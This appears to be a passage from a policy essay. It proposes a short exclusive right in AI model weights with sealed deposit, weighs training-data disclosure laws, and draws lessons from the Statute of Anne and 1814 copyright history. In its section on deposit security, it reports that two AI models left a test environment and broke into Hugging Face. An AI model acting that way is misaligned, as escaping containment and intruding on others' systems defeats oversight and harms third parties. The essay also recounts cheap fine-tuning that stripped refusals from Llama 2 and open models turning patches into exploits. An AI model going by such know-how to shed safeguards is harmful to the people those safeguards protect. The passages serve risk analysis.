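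Strumpf also says that profit shares per page fell after 1814, but MacGarvie and Moser's table shows them rising slightly, from £17.19 to £18.09 per 100 pages. A large rise would have been surprising, because publishers paid out profit shares as copies sold. The added years of copyright could raise those payments only decades later, unless publishers charged more from the start.

Higher pay also does not prove that authors wrote more. Strumpf points out that some of the most notable Romantic writers were German, and the German states had almost no copyright law at the time.

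### What it did to prices

Another accidental effect of the act of 1814 was to double the term for books whose authors died within 14 years of publication, from 14 years to 28. Books by living authors gained much less, since the average author was 42 at publication and could expect to live another 28 years. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, compared how prices changed for the two groups after 1814, because anything that affected all books, such as cheaper paper or more readers, should have moved both. They found that doubling the term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50 per cent.

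An earlier version, *Dead Poet's Property* (2015), put the increase at 147 per cent. Its data covered 1,072 editions, but only 45 of the recent titles were by dead authors, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The average price of those 45 titles rose from about 18 to 38 shillings, while books by living authors became slightly cheaper. The paper also checked books whose authors had died between 14 and 28 years after publication. The law already gave these books 28 years of protection, and their prices did not rise similarly. This makes it less likely that readers had developed a taste for dead authors.

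According to *Dead Poet's Property*, the right to sell a book in 20 years' time affects its price now because a publisher with more time can sell to rich readers first and to everyone else later. Suppose readers value a book at anything from nothing to 30 shillings, spread evenly, and that printing costs nothing. A publisher that controls the book for one period does best by charging 15 shillings. If it has two periods and is in no hurry for the money, it does best by charging 20 shillings at first and 10 later, so the keenest readers pay more and the others have to wait.

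Publishers told Parliament that the extra years were worth little. In 1818 Owen Rees, of the publisher Longman, said he would give up the added 14 years to avoid supplying 11 free copies to libraries. He had an obvious reason to play down their value. But if both he and the price data are right, readers paid a good deal more for books because of an extension that publishers hardly wanted.

Evidence from modern books is less settled. The economist Imke Reimers concluded in 2019 that copyright raises book prices and leaves society worse off, setting aside its effect on how much gets written. *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, a comment on her work, runs her model with corrected sales figures and gets the opposite result for welfare. Pollock (2008), in *Forever Minus a Day?*, weighs the incentive to create against the cost to the public, using data on books and recordings, and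 estimates the best copyright term at about 15 years, which is close to Parliament's 14, presumably by coincidence. An earlier version of the paper, Pollock (2007), argues that the best level of protection falls as production gets cheaper. If so, AI that makes writing and illustration cheaper is a reason to shorten copyright terms.

### A formula for weights

The developer of a model needs enough time to earn back the cost of training. Let m be the yearly margin when the model comes out, meaning its revenue minus the cost of running it. The margin then shrinks at a rate d as better models appear. Investors also value later money less, at a rate r. A year's margin at time t is therefore worth m × e^(−(r+d)t) today. Adding this up from the start to year T gives

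m × (1 − e^(−(r+d)T)) / (r+d).

If the right never ended, the total would be m/(r+d). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share of lifetime value that the owner has earned by year T:

1 − e^(−(r+d)T).

The inputs here are invented. If r is 0.05 and d is 0.15 for a book that keeps selling, its owner earns 45 per cent of the book's lifetime value in the first three years and 94 per cent in the first 14. If r is 0.1 and d is 0.9 for a model, the margin halves about every nine months, and the developer earns 95 per cent of the model's lifetime value in the first three years.

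To find out when the developer gets back a training cost C, set the value earned by year T equal to C and solve for T:

T = −ln(1 − C(r+d)/m) / (r+d).

If training costs $500 million, the starting margin is $800 million a year and r+d is 1, the calculated term of control is 0.98 years. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| Cost $500m, margin $800m, r+d = 1 | 1 year |
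| One training run in four fails, so each success must recover $667m | 1.8 years |
| Starting margin of $550m | 2.4 years |
| Faster decline, r+d = 1.5 | 1.8 years |
| Still faster decline, r+d = 1.6 or more | Never |

The last row matters most for choosing a term. If a model loses its value quickly enough, no term can make the investment pay off, because the later years are worth almost nothing. In the first case, extending protection from three years to 14 would add only about $40 million to the developer's lifetime value of $800 million. A developer that asks for 14 years because training is expensive would gain very little money from the longer term, and the public would have to wait another 11 years for the model.

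### How realistic the rates are

The decline assumed for models may be too slow. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If the margin halved every three months, the model in the example would earn less than $280 million over its whole life and never recover its cost. Margins probably fall more slowly than that, because customers who have built software around a model do not switch as soon as another matches its scores. Developers do not publish margins for each model, so outsiders cannot check this. Still, on this evidence, three years is more likely to be too long than too short.

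The rate for books fits only the ones that lasted. Amelia Opie's *Tales of Real Life* came out in 1813 and earned her £413 in profit shares over the following decades, according to the ledgers that MacGarvie and Moser used. About 85 per cent of that had come in by January 1816, whereas a decline of 0.15 a year would have produced only 31 per cent by then. By contrast, Adam Smith's publishers still thought the second term of *The Wealth of Nations* was worth £300. A 14-year term was far longer than most novels needed, and it mattered mainly for the few books that lasted.

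The formula also omits several factors. Sales of a new model usually grow before they shrink, which delays recovery of the training cost. Some of that cost goes to data and methods that the developer will reuse in its next model, which shortens the recovery time. The developer can also keep selling a reliable service after the right ends, as publishers still sell Jane Austen's novels. But free copies of last year's model may force the developer to lower the price of its current one.

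More importantly, the formula gives the shortest term that repays the developer without counting what the public loses while it waits for that term to end. It also assumes that the margin depends on the legal right, but a developer that keeps its weights secret can earn the same money without that right.

### Works and models that already exist

The 21-year term for existing books ran from 1710, however old the book was. A sermon from March 1710 got the same term as the plays of Shakespeare, who had been dead for 94 years. The act of 1624 had been stricter with existing patents. It let them run only if their original term was 21 years or less, so a patent from 1610 would have ended by 1631.

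The 21-year term for existing books could not encourage anyone to write them. It is easier to understand as a concession to get the booksellers to accept a limit, which they stopped accepting once the term ran out. After losing in the House of Lords in 1774, they asked for a further 14 years on every book already printed, whether or not its right had ended. Edinburgh booksellers, who lived partly by reprinting, said this would ruin many families. The bill passed the Commons but stalled in the Lords. The act of 1814 extended the rights in many existing books. In 1998 the US Congress added 20 years to existing copyrights after lobbying by Disney, whose first Mickey Mouse film would otherwise have entered the public domain a few years later.

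A legislature drafting a training right or a right in weights has to make the same choice. Suppose a law that takes effect in January 2028 creates a training right lasting 14 years from a work's publication and a right in weights lasting three years from a model's release.

| Rule for what already exists | A novel published in January 2010 | A model released in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No right | Anyone may train on it | Anyone with the file may copy it |
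| Count from the original date | The right would have ended in 2024 | Protected until January 2029 |
| Fresh term, as in 1710 | Protected until January 2042 | Protected until January 2031 |

For models, the fresh term is the worst choice because, at the rates above, the developer would have earned 86 per cent of the model's lifetime value before the law began, and it trained the model without any promise of protection. The law should grant no right over weights that are already public. If a developer has kept its weights secret, the law could at least encourage it to publish them by offering whatever remains of the three years in return.

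Existing works are harder, because fairness matters as well as incentives. Counting from publication would leave out the author of the 2010 novel, even if developers are still training on it. A new 14-year veto would go too far the other way, because developers would need permission from the owners of billions of old works. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers train on older works but make them pay for five years, through a collecting society. Like the 21 years that the 1710 statute gave to books already in print, this would be a settlement with existing rights holders. The law should say that the five years will not be renewed, and that any later extension applies only to later works and models. A future legislature could repeal that provision, but it would have to do so openly.

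A new law should cover only what happens after it takes effect, so it would not penalize past training. The act of 1710 likewise imposed no penalties for earlier reprints. Lawsuits over earlier copying could continue under existing copyright law. The new law should make this explicit, because the 1710 act's vague clause about older claims helped the booksellers keep arguing for decades. A developer that kept selling an old model would owe the five years' payments on new revenue, but not on revenue it had already earned.

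### Separate terms for books and weights

A training right that lasted as long as copyright would cover many works that nobody sells. Of 10,027 books published in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001. With a 14-year training right, developers could train on older works freely, while ordinary copyright would still stop them from reprinting a novel or selling a model that recites it. Fourteen years is a defensible starting point, but nobody has measured how long a typical work stays valuable for training. A news report may lose most of that value in a week, while a good algebra textbook may keep it for decades.

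The Berne Convention, the main international copyright agreement, requires its members to protect most works for at least 50 years after the author's death, so a country that treats training as ordinary copying could not let the right lapse after 14 years. It would have to write an exception that meets the convention's conditions, or create the training right separately from copyright.

No single term would suit both books and model weights. A three-year term would give the owner of a durable book less than half of its lifetime value. A 14-year term would be practically perpetual for a model, because at the assumed rate of decline its annual margin would fall from $800 million to about $54 million after three years and less than $3,000 after 14. Researchers might still want the weights by then, but hardly any business would. The durable book in the example would still earn 12 per cent of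 its original margin after 14 years, so readers would get a book that people still wanted to buy.

By 1814, British law protected different kinds of work for different lengths of time. Engravings had 28 years, sculptures 14, and fabric designs no more than three months, as Deazley notes in his account of that year's act. A three-year term for model weights would fall within that range.

A short term also needs a firm starting date. The chip law's term starts at registration or first commercial use, whichever comes first. That rule would suit weights too, provided that "use" includes a developer's use of the model in its own business. Otherwise a developer could profit from a model privately for a year and then claim the full three years. As with databases, an updated version should get a new term only for its own weights, and the old version's term should still end on its original date.

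With separate terms, the developer's right in a model's weights could expire while some of the books it was trained on still had ten years of their training right left. The authors could then claim payment from every company that ran the expired model, but each company, even one that earned almost nothing from it, would have to keep accounts for a collecting society. Ending the authors' claims on that model when the developer's right ends would be simpler. If payments are a fixed share of revenue, and revenue falls as fast as the margin, this would cost authors about 5 per cent of the total they would have received from the model. They would keep their full rights over the training of the next model.

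## Requiring deposit and releasing models when the term ends

If a three-year right in a model's weights ends while the only copies are on the developer's servers, nobody else can use them. A law on weights therefore has to make the developer deposit a copy outside the company. The act of 1710 similarly required the owners of new books to supply nine copies for libraries, but publishers found ways to avoid doing so.

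### How publishers avoided the deposit

Before publication, printers had to take the nine copies to Stationers' Hall for the royal library, Oxford, Cambridge, the four Scottish universities, Sion College in London and the Faculty of Advocates in Edinburgh. Under the text that Tallmo reproduces, the company's warehouse-keeper had ten days to hand over a copy once a library asked for it. A library that did not get its book could sue for the penalty.

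Registration was separate from deposit and gave owners the act's penalties against copiers. Booksellers came to assume that they owed copies only of books they had registered. An owner who thought nobody would reprint a book could therefore save nine copies by not registering it. That mattered most for expensive books with small print runs, since nine copies are 3.6 per cent of an edition of 250 but less than 1 per cent of an edition of 1,000.

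In 1798 owners lost most of their remaining reason to register when the court in *Beckford v. Hood* let an author sue a copier for damages even though he had not registered his book. Deazley reports that registrations fell from about 620 a year in the five years before the ruling to about 370 a year in the five years after it. An act of 1801 raised the number of deposit copies to eleven by adding two Irish libraries, but its wording seemed to confirm that owners had to deposit copies only of registered books.

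Basil Montagu, a barrister, discovered the effect when he went to Cambridge University Library for a volume of law reports that included *Beckford v. Hood* and found that the library did not have it. He then looked for the 391 books he knew about from 1803 and found only 22, or about 6 per cent, in the main library. He had underestimated the year's output, so the true share was even lower.

### University of Cambridge v. Bryer

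Montagu argued in 1805 that an owner who did not register a book lost the right to claim penalties from infringers but still had to deliver the deposit copies. Cambridge tested his argument in 1811 by suing Henry Bryer, who had printed a work of political history without delivering a copy. The London booksellers paid for Bryer's defence and hired the barrister Henry Brougham.

Cambridge won in 1812. Lord Ellenborough held that Parliament had required deposit "to make learning easy of access". Justice Le Blanc argued more persuasively that because owners had had an effective remedy without registering since *Beckford*, the libraries should get their copies without registration too.

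Within three weeks the booksellers petitioned Parliament, complaining that eleven free copies would discourage literature. One of them told a select committee about an author who would destroy a half-printed work rather than supply the copies. The booksellers asked for a limit of five copies and an exemption for books costing more than ten guineas. The committee kept the deposit but suggested that the copies could be on cheaper paper and delivered only on request. Parliament cut the number to five in 1836 and compensated the libraries that no longer received copies.

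A duty tied to an optional benefit works only while owners want the benefit and cannot get it another way. *Beckford* gave owners most of the benefits of registration without registering, so many stopped registering and the libraries stopped receiving books. *Bryer* tied the duty to publication, which no publisher could do without. The libraries could also enforce the duty themselves, and they wanted the books enough to go to court.

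A law on weights would face the *Beckford* problem from the start, because secrecy already gives developers most of what a new right would offer. If deposit were only a condition of that right, most of the developers who accepted would be those that already planned to publish their weights. To reach the others, a legislature would have to tie deposit to something they need. It could offer a statutory licence to train on other people's works as a fair exchange for deposit, but a developer that trains abroad could do without the licence. Making deposit a condition of selling the model in the country would be harder to avoid.

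### What expiry does for a secret file

When the copyright in Thomson's *The Seasons* ended, shops and homes all over Britain had copies. A printer who wanted to reissue the poem only had to buy one. The copies deposited in libraries preserved books and helped readers who could not afford them, but printers could have reissued the poem without the deposited copies.

A closed model has no copies in circulation. If the developer's right ended, competitors could legally copy the weights but would have no way to get them, and the developer could keep selling access or delete the file. The closest equivalent in 1710 was an unpublished manuscript. Nobody could reprint that either, but it earned nothing while it stayed unpublished, whereas secret weights can earn hundreds of millions of dollars. A law on weights would therefore depend on deposit, which was only a side condition in the Statute of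 Anne.

### What developers must disclose about training data

Today's disclosure laws cover training data but not model weights. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews recent laws and proposals and finds none that would require developers to disclose weights or measure how much a particular work influenced a model's outputs.

The EU's AI Act requires training summaries. In July 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces this requirement, issued a six-page form for them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form's three parts. The first identifies the developer, the model and the general kinds of data. The second lists the sources, such as public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers how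 the developer dealt with opt-outs and illegal content.

Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, notes that the form lets developers describe private datasets in general terms without naming any works. A large developer has to name only the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each, so a novelist's personal website is unlikely to be listed.

New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the summaries among the duties the Commission now enforces. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,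 and can evaluate models and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, with exceptions for security, aircraft and national defence. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites that covers 12 topics, including whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law sets no standard form for the summary and names no agency to enforce the requirement. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general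 unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

Some proposals go further. The European Parliament has called for a list of every protected work used in training. A bill in the US Congress, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would make developers publish a record of their training data and a record, updated monthly, of the data their models use when answering questions.

### Who has complied

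In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, at 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether it had used public data by writing that it follows all laws on personal information.

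In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that the leading developers had still published nothing that met the requirement. It argues that if small teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. Rich companies can do the work, but the small projects had less to lose by answering, and one of them, Bria, had trained only on licensed data. Both searches took place before the Commission could issue fines, so they show how developers behaved when delay carried no penalty. The scores measure how completely a developer filled in the form, so a false answer could still score well.

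California got quicker results from the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents when AB 2013 took effect, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on each of the 12 topics, and Anthropic's is more structured. California accepts short, general answers, which are easier to publish.

### Can an author find her book?

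A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. A summary might show that the developer used a large collection of books, but it would not show whether hers was among them. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit a text and learn whether it was used in training. They found no law that requires it. Questioning the model is a poor substitute, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it.

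Publishing a complete list would be difficult. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, notes that text collected from the web often lacks reliable title or author information, and that checking millions of items could drive small developers out of the market. Publishing the dataset itself would give everyone free copies of the books in it. Buick also cites a 2024 newspaper investigation which found that many AI companies did not keep records of their training data because they feared the records would be used as evidence against them.

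A search service would avoid most of these problems. A public body would hold an index of the training text, and the novelist would enter a few distinctive sentences from her book. She would learn whether they were in the data without seeing anyone else's work. Authors in the *Bartz* settlement got a similar tool, a searchable list of the books it covered, but only after a lawsuit.

Developers have a good reason to resist such a service. Anthropic paid about $3,100 a book in that settlement, while failing to post a California summary might cost $2,500. Shen and colleagues warn that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law to avoid giving copyright owners evidence. To deter this, the penalty must exceed the liability that disclosure would reveal, which is possible in the EU but not in California.

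Registers of opt-outs put the work on creators instead. Spawning, a start-up, has run a private one since 2022, and by March 2023 it held requests to keep about 80 million images out of the training of one model, Stable Diffusion 3. Developers respect it voluntarily. In the winter of 2025–26, the European Commission consulted on which machine-readable opt-outs developers should have to recognise. *Beckford* is relevant here too, because creators will register only if developers must obey the register. A membership search would let creators check whether developers had done so.

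### Public, sealed and supervised copies

A legislature that wanted a deposit of weights could choose among three arrangements.

| | Public copy | Sealed copy | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights during the term? | Anyone | The developer and a library or regulator | Only the developer |
| Risk of theft | No secret left to steal | Depends on the custodian's security | Little more than before |
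| Main cost | Storage and downloads | Security, and checking the file | Staff, and computers to run old models |
| What happens when the term ends? | Anyone may use the copy they have | The custodian can publish it | Nothing, unless the developer hands over the file |

A public copy is the closest to the deposit of 1710, and it is cheap to store. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which a library could store for $1,680 a year if storage costs $25 per terabyte a month. The difficulty is enforcing the developer's right during the term. A pirated book is easy to recognise, but a company that secretly runs someone else's model shows its customers only the outputs.

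A sealed copy would keep the secret until the term ended, but it would also give thieves a new target. In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and judged that no developer could yet protect them against the most capable states. AI systems are also becoming a threat to stored weights. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, according to a Chinese business report, 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

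Depositing sealed weights at nine libraries would increase the risk of theft. If each library had a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy to a thief in any year, the chance of at least one theft over three years would be 42 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a single library. It would be safer to encrypt the weights and divide the key. One library could hold the encrypted file offline, and nine institutions could each hold part of the key, with any five parts enough to open the file. A thief would then have to rob five institutions as well as the library, and the file could still be opened if four institutions lost their parts. A second encrypted copy elsewhere would protect against fire.

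The custodian would also have to check that it had received the right file, because a developer could hand over a damaged one or a weaker model than the one it sells. The custodian could detect most substitutions by running the same prompts through the deposited copy and the public service and comparing the probabilities that each assigns to the next word. This would require expensive computers, but only for a few days. The checks and security would make a sealed deposit much more expensive than storing books, but still far cheaper than a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

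Under supervised access, officials or approved researchers would test the model on the developer's own machines. The Commission's power to evaluate models is the closest current example. This adds little risk of theft and is enough to investigate a complaint or a safety problem. But it can't ensure that the model is released when the right ends, because the developer could delete the weights or go bankrupt before anyone else had a copy.

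A sealed copy is therefore the best choice for closed models, with supervised access for anyone who has a good reason to examine a model before the term ends. Patent law has a precedent for this. Other scientists often cannot reproduce a new microorganism from a written description alone, so an inventor can deposit a sample in a recognised collection. A 1977 treaty requires the collection to keep the sample for at least 30 years, longer than a patent normally lasts.

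### What a usable deposit contains

Unlike a library book, a weights file can't be used on its own. The custodian needs the code that describes how the weights fit together and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive the wrong words and produce nonsense. The custodian also needs the settings and the software that ran the model, including any parts written for a particular kind of chip.

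Documentation should cover what the developer trained on, how it tested the model and what faults it found. Many developers also use separate filters that block dangerous requests or stop the model from quoting books. These filters are not part of the weights, so a model deposited without them would behave differently from the product people used. The training data would also help researchers, but it contains other people's protected works, so a library could keep it sealed for longer and use it to run the membership search.

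### What the public would gain from release

Release lets other companies offer the same model, and competition should then push its price down towards the cost of running it, just as Donaldson's cheap reprints lowered the price of books. Open-weight models already put pressure on prices. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes them as much cheaper to run than closed ones. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much for that model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Users can also adapt a downloaded model and run it on their own machines, so a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to anybody.

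Releasing the weights would also help researchers. A psychologist who tested a closed chatbot in 2024 cannot repeat the experiment if the developer has withdrawn the chatbot. With the weights, she could run the experiment again and examine the model's internal workings, which paying customers cannot see.

Old models are also worth keeping for historical reasons. Hundreds of millions of people took advice from chatbots in the mid-2020s, and historians will want to know what advice they got. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights this way is better than deleting them, but a library would probably outlast the company.

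### What release would risk

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If a regulator discovers a year later that a model is unusually good at designing pathogens, it can punish people who misuse the model, but it cannot get the copies back.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from a downloaded model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training, after which Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model refused almost no harmful requests. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. When the safety organisation SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military uses, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

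The danger from hacking is already real. When the makers of a program fix a security fault, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks people have exaggerated the cyber threat from open models. Claude Mythos's hacking skills alarmed many people when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 has now reached that level, but he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release, though so short a period without a disaster is weak evidence in either direction. He thinks open weights speed up a risk that was coming anyway, and notes that an attacker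 with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a website. But a wave of serious security faults followed his first article, and he admits that he is nervous about his prediction and is not an expert on the subject.

Released weights can also expose other people's texts. As the Harry Potter tests showed, a model can hold long passages of a book whose copyright will outlast the right in the weights by decades. Someone with the file can query it as often as they like without the developer's filters. Weights can expose personal information in the same way, and a person who persuades the developer to delete it cannot make every downloader delete it too. A custodian should therefore test a model for copyrighted passages and personal information before publishing it.

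### Three months behind, or six

The effect of releasing a model depends on what people can already download. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind closed models, counting from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap could be longer.

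The gap looks wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

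The studies used different tests, and Epoch AI's came out before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these figures do not prove that hacking skills spread half as fast as other abilities. But there is at least one reason for the two gaps to differ. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, so a model can be three months behind in general and further behind in hacking.

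People who favour release can argue that releasing a three-year-old model would add almost no danger. If open-weight models stay three months behind, equally good ones will have been free to download for two years and nine months by then, or two years and five months if the gap is seven months. Supporters can also tell developers that they would lose little, since customers would already have free alternatives.

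The same figures weaken the economic case for release. A three-year term ending in December 2026 would release models from December 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, at 94.1 on a combined scale, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model from May 2024. Hardly any business would switch from a free model like DeepSeek V3 to an older one. The remaining value is for research and preservation, and a library could support both without letting everyone download the weights.

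Opponents have a stronger argument in the hacking gap between closed and open-weight models. Those six or seven months give software companies time to use the best closed models to find and fix faults in their software before every criminal has a similar model. A law that forced developers to publish new models at once would take that time away, but a three-year term would not. Opponents can also argue that an average score may hide one dangerous skill that no open-weight model has.

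Both sides assume that companies will keep publishing open-weight models. The best ones come from China, and if their developers stopped publishing, open models could fall years behind closed ones. Releasing closed models at the end of a term would then do far more for competition, but it would also be more dangerous. A law should therefore not assume that a three-year-old model will always be harmless or obsolete.

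### Automatic release or a safety assessment

Automatic release is cheap to administer and hard to manipulate, because the custodian publishes the file on a fixed date and no official has to decide anything. It also follows the act of 1710 most closely, because the right in a book ended after a set number of years even if the book was seditious. Parliament could rely on other laws to deal with dangerous books, but such laws could not retrieve copies of a dangerous model once it had been released.

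An assessment could stop such a release, but officials will get the blame if they release a model that someone misuses, while hardly anyone will notice if they hold back a harmless one. The developer also has a reason to exaggerate the danger. In the earlier example of a model whose margin starts at $800 million a year, a fourth year of control would be worth up to $35 million to the developer at the start of that year. That is small compared with the model's lifetime earnings, but enough to pay for a large legal effort to delay release. Without a deadline, the assessment could therefore bring back perpetual control.

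Developers have already combined testing with a fixed release date. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, which it did. But Moonshot set its own standard for the tests, and nobody outside the company could check the results before the release. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and looked for signs of misuse during that time.

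The best rule would make release the default and let a public body object during the last six months of the term. The body would have to show that the model adds a serious danger beyond that of models anyone can already download. Most three-year-old models would pass this test easily while the present gap lasts. The body should publish its reasons for any objection, and the objection should lapse after a year unless the body proves its case again. Researchers should also be able to challenge an objection in court, just as Cambridge was able to sue Bryer.

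If a model fails, the developer could offer a version with the dangerous skill removed. The body should accept it only if it tries to restore the skill and can't, because someone with the weights may be able to do so with little extra training. Otherwise the copy should stay sealed, with supervised access for researchers. The developer's right should still end on the original date, so that building something dangerous doesn't earn it a longer monopoly. After that date the developer could not sue anyone who had obtained the weights honestly, though the public would still have to wait for the file.

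## Testing three draft laws on one invented model

Reviewing old weights before their release would be only one part of a law on AI, and its effects would depend on the law's rules on payment, refusal and training data. Whole laws are easier to compare when they apply to the same model, so the three drafts here are all applied to an invented chatbot model called Larch.

| Part of the example | Invented figure |
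|---|---|
| Books in the training data | 480,000 |
| Web pages | 1 billion |
| Users' conversations with an earlier model | 50 million |
| Annotators' ratings of answers | 2 million |
| Cost of training the weights | $500 million |
| Revenue at release | $1.2 billion a year |
| Margin after running costs, at release | $800 million a year |
| Decline of revenue and margin | Both halve about every nine months |

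Larch's training data also included public weather records, which anyone may copy. The number of books is close to the 482,460 in the *Bartz* settlement, and the cost, margin and decline match those in the earlier calculation of a term for weights. The draft laws, including their rates and terms, are also invented. Any further invented figure follows the word "suppose".

### The three drafts

All three laws take effect in the year the developer trains and releases Larch. They treat older works as if they had been published that year.

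Draft A gives creators an exclusive training right that they cannot assign. They can license it for up to three years at a time, and a licence covers any model the developer trains during those years. The right lasts 14 years, plus another 14 if the creator is still alive, so companies that hold the right in their employees' work get only the first 14. Authors, owners of web pages and users who wrote something original in a conversation may all refuse, and the developer pays those who agree. An annotator who only marked one answer as better than another gets nothing. Only the developer holds a copy of the weights.

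Draft B leaves creators with the copyright they already have. The developer gets the sole right to copy Larch's weights for three years if it deposits a sealed copy with a public custodian. The custodian publishes the weights when the term ends, unless a review finds that publication would add a serious danger. During the term, the developer may refuse to let competitors copy the weights. The draft requires no payments.

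Draft C gives nobody a new right to refuse training on their work. Developers may train on any work they obtained lawfully, but they must describe their training data publicly and give a public body a searchable index of the text. They must also pay 2 per cent of the model's revenue to creators, through collecting societies, until the works are 14 years old. Creators cannot waive or sell their share. The developer keeps the only copy of the weights.

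| What becomes free | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | Nothing new | Larch's weights, unless the review stops their release | Nothing new |
| After 14 years | Training on works by companies and by authors who have died | Nothing more | Training on all the works without payment |
| After 28 years | Training on all the works | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Under all three, ordinary copyright still stops people from reprinting the books.

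Draft C is close to the Indian committee's scheme of December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls that scheme probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to set up payment for AI training. Rights holders would have to register their works to be paid. Developers would owe royalties only once they commercialised their AI tools, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). In reply, the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) argues that the scheme threatens to stall innovation and would also fail creators. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not published it in October (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). No country has yet shown how such a scheme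 works in practice.

### What the books would cost

The HarperCollins deal of 2024 set a price of $5,000 a title for three years. At that price, 480,000 books would cost $2.4 billion, or $800 million a year. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $240 million, or $80 million a year. The table compares, in millions of dollars, these sums with what Larch earns and with the payment under Draft C.

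| Year | Larch's margin | Books at $5,000 | Books at $500 | 2 per cent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 527 | 800 | 80 | 16 |
| 2 | 214 | 800 | 80 | 6 |
| 3 | 87 | 800 | 80 | 3 |
| Total | about 830 | 2,400 | 240 | 25 |

After the $500 million spent on training Larch, about $330 million is left for everything else. The full price of the books is more than seven times that. A developer could pay it only by spreading the licences over eight models as successful as Larch, all trained within three years, or by using money from another business. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent more than $60 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, so either could pay $800 million a year.

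At a tenth of the price, Larch could pay for its own books and have about $90 million left. The flat fee would still take nearly all of its margin in the third year. Under Draft A the developer would also need licences for a billion web pages. The $90 million comes to nine cents a page, far less than the cost of finding the owners, so in practice the developer would leave most of the pages out.

At either price, a start-up with $100 million from investors could not pay for both Larch's library and a large training run. But at $500 a title, it could license 20,000 books for $10 million and train a small specialised model.

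Draft C's levy would give each book only about $52 over three years, even if the web pages got nothing. The levy would have to take 19 per cent of Larch's revenue to match $500 a title, and 193 per cent to match $5,000, which is impossible. The HarperCollins price is therefore a poor guide to what half a million books are worth to one model. It was an offer for selected nonfiction, and a buyer of whole libraries would demand a discount.

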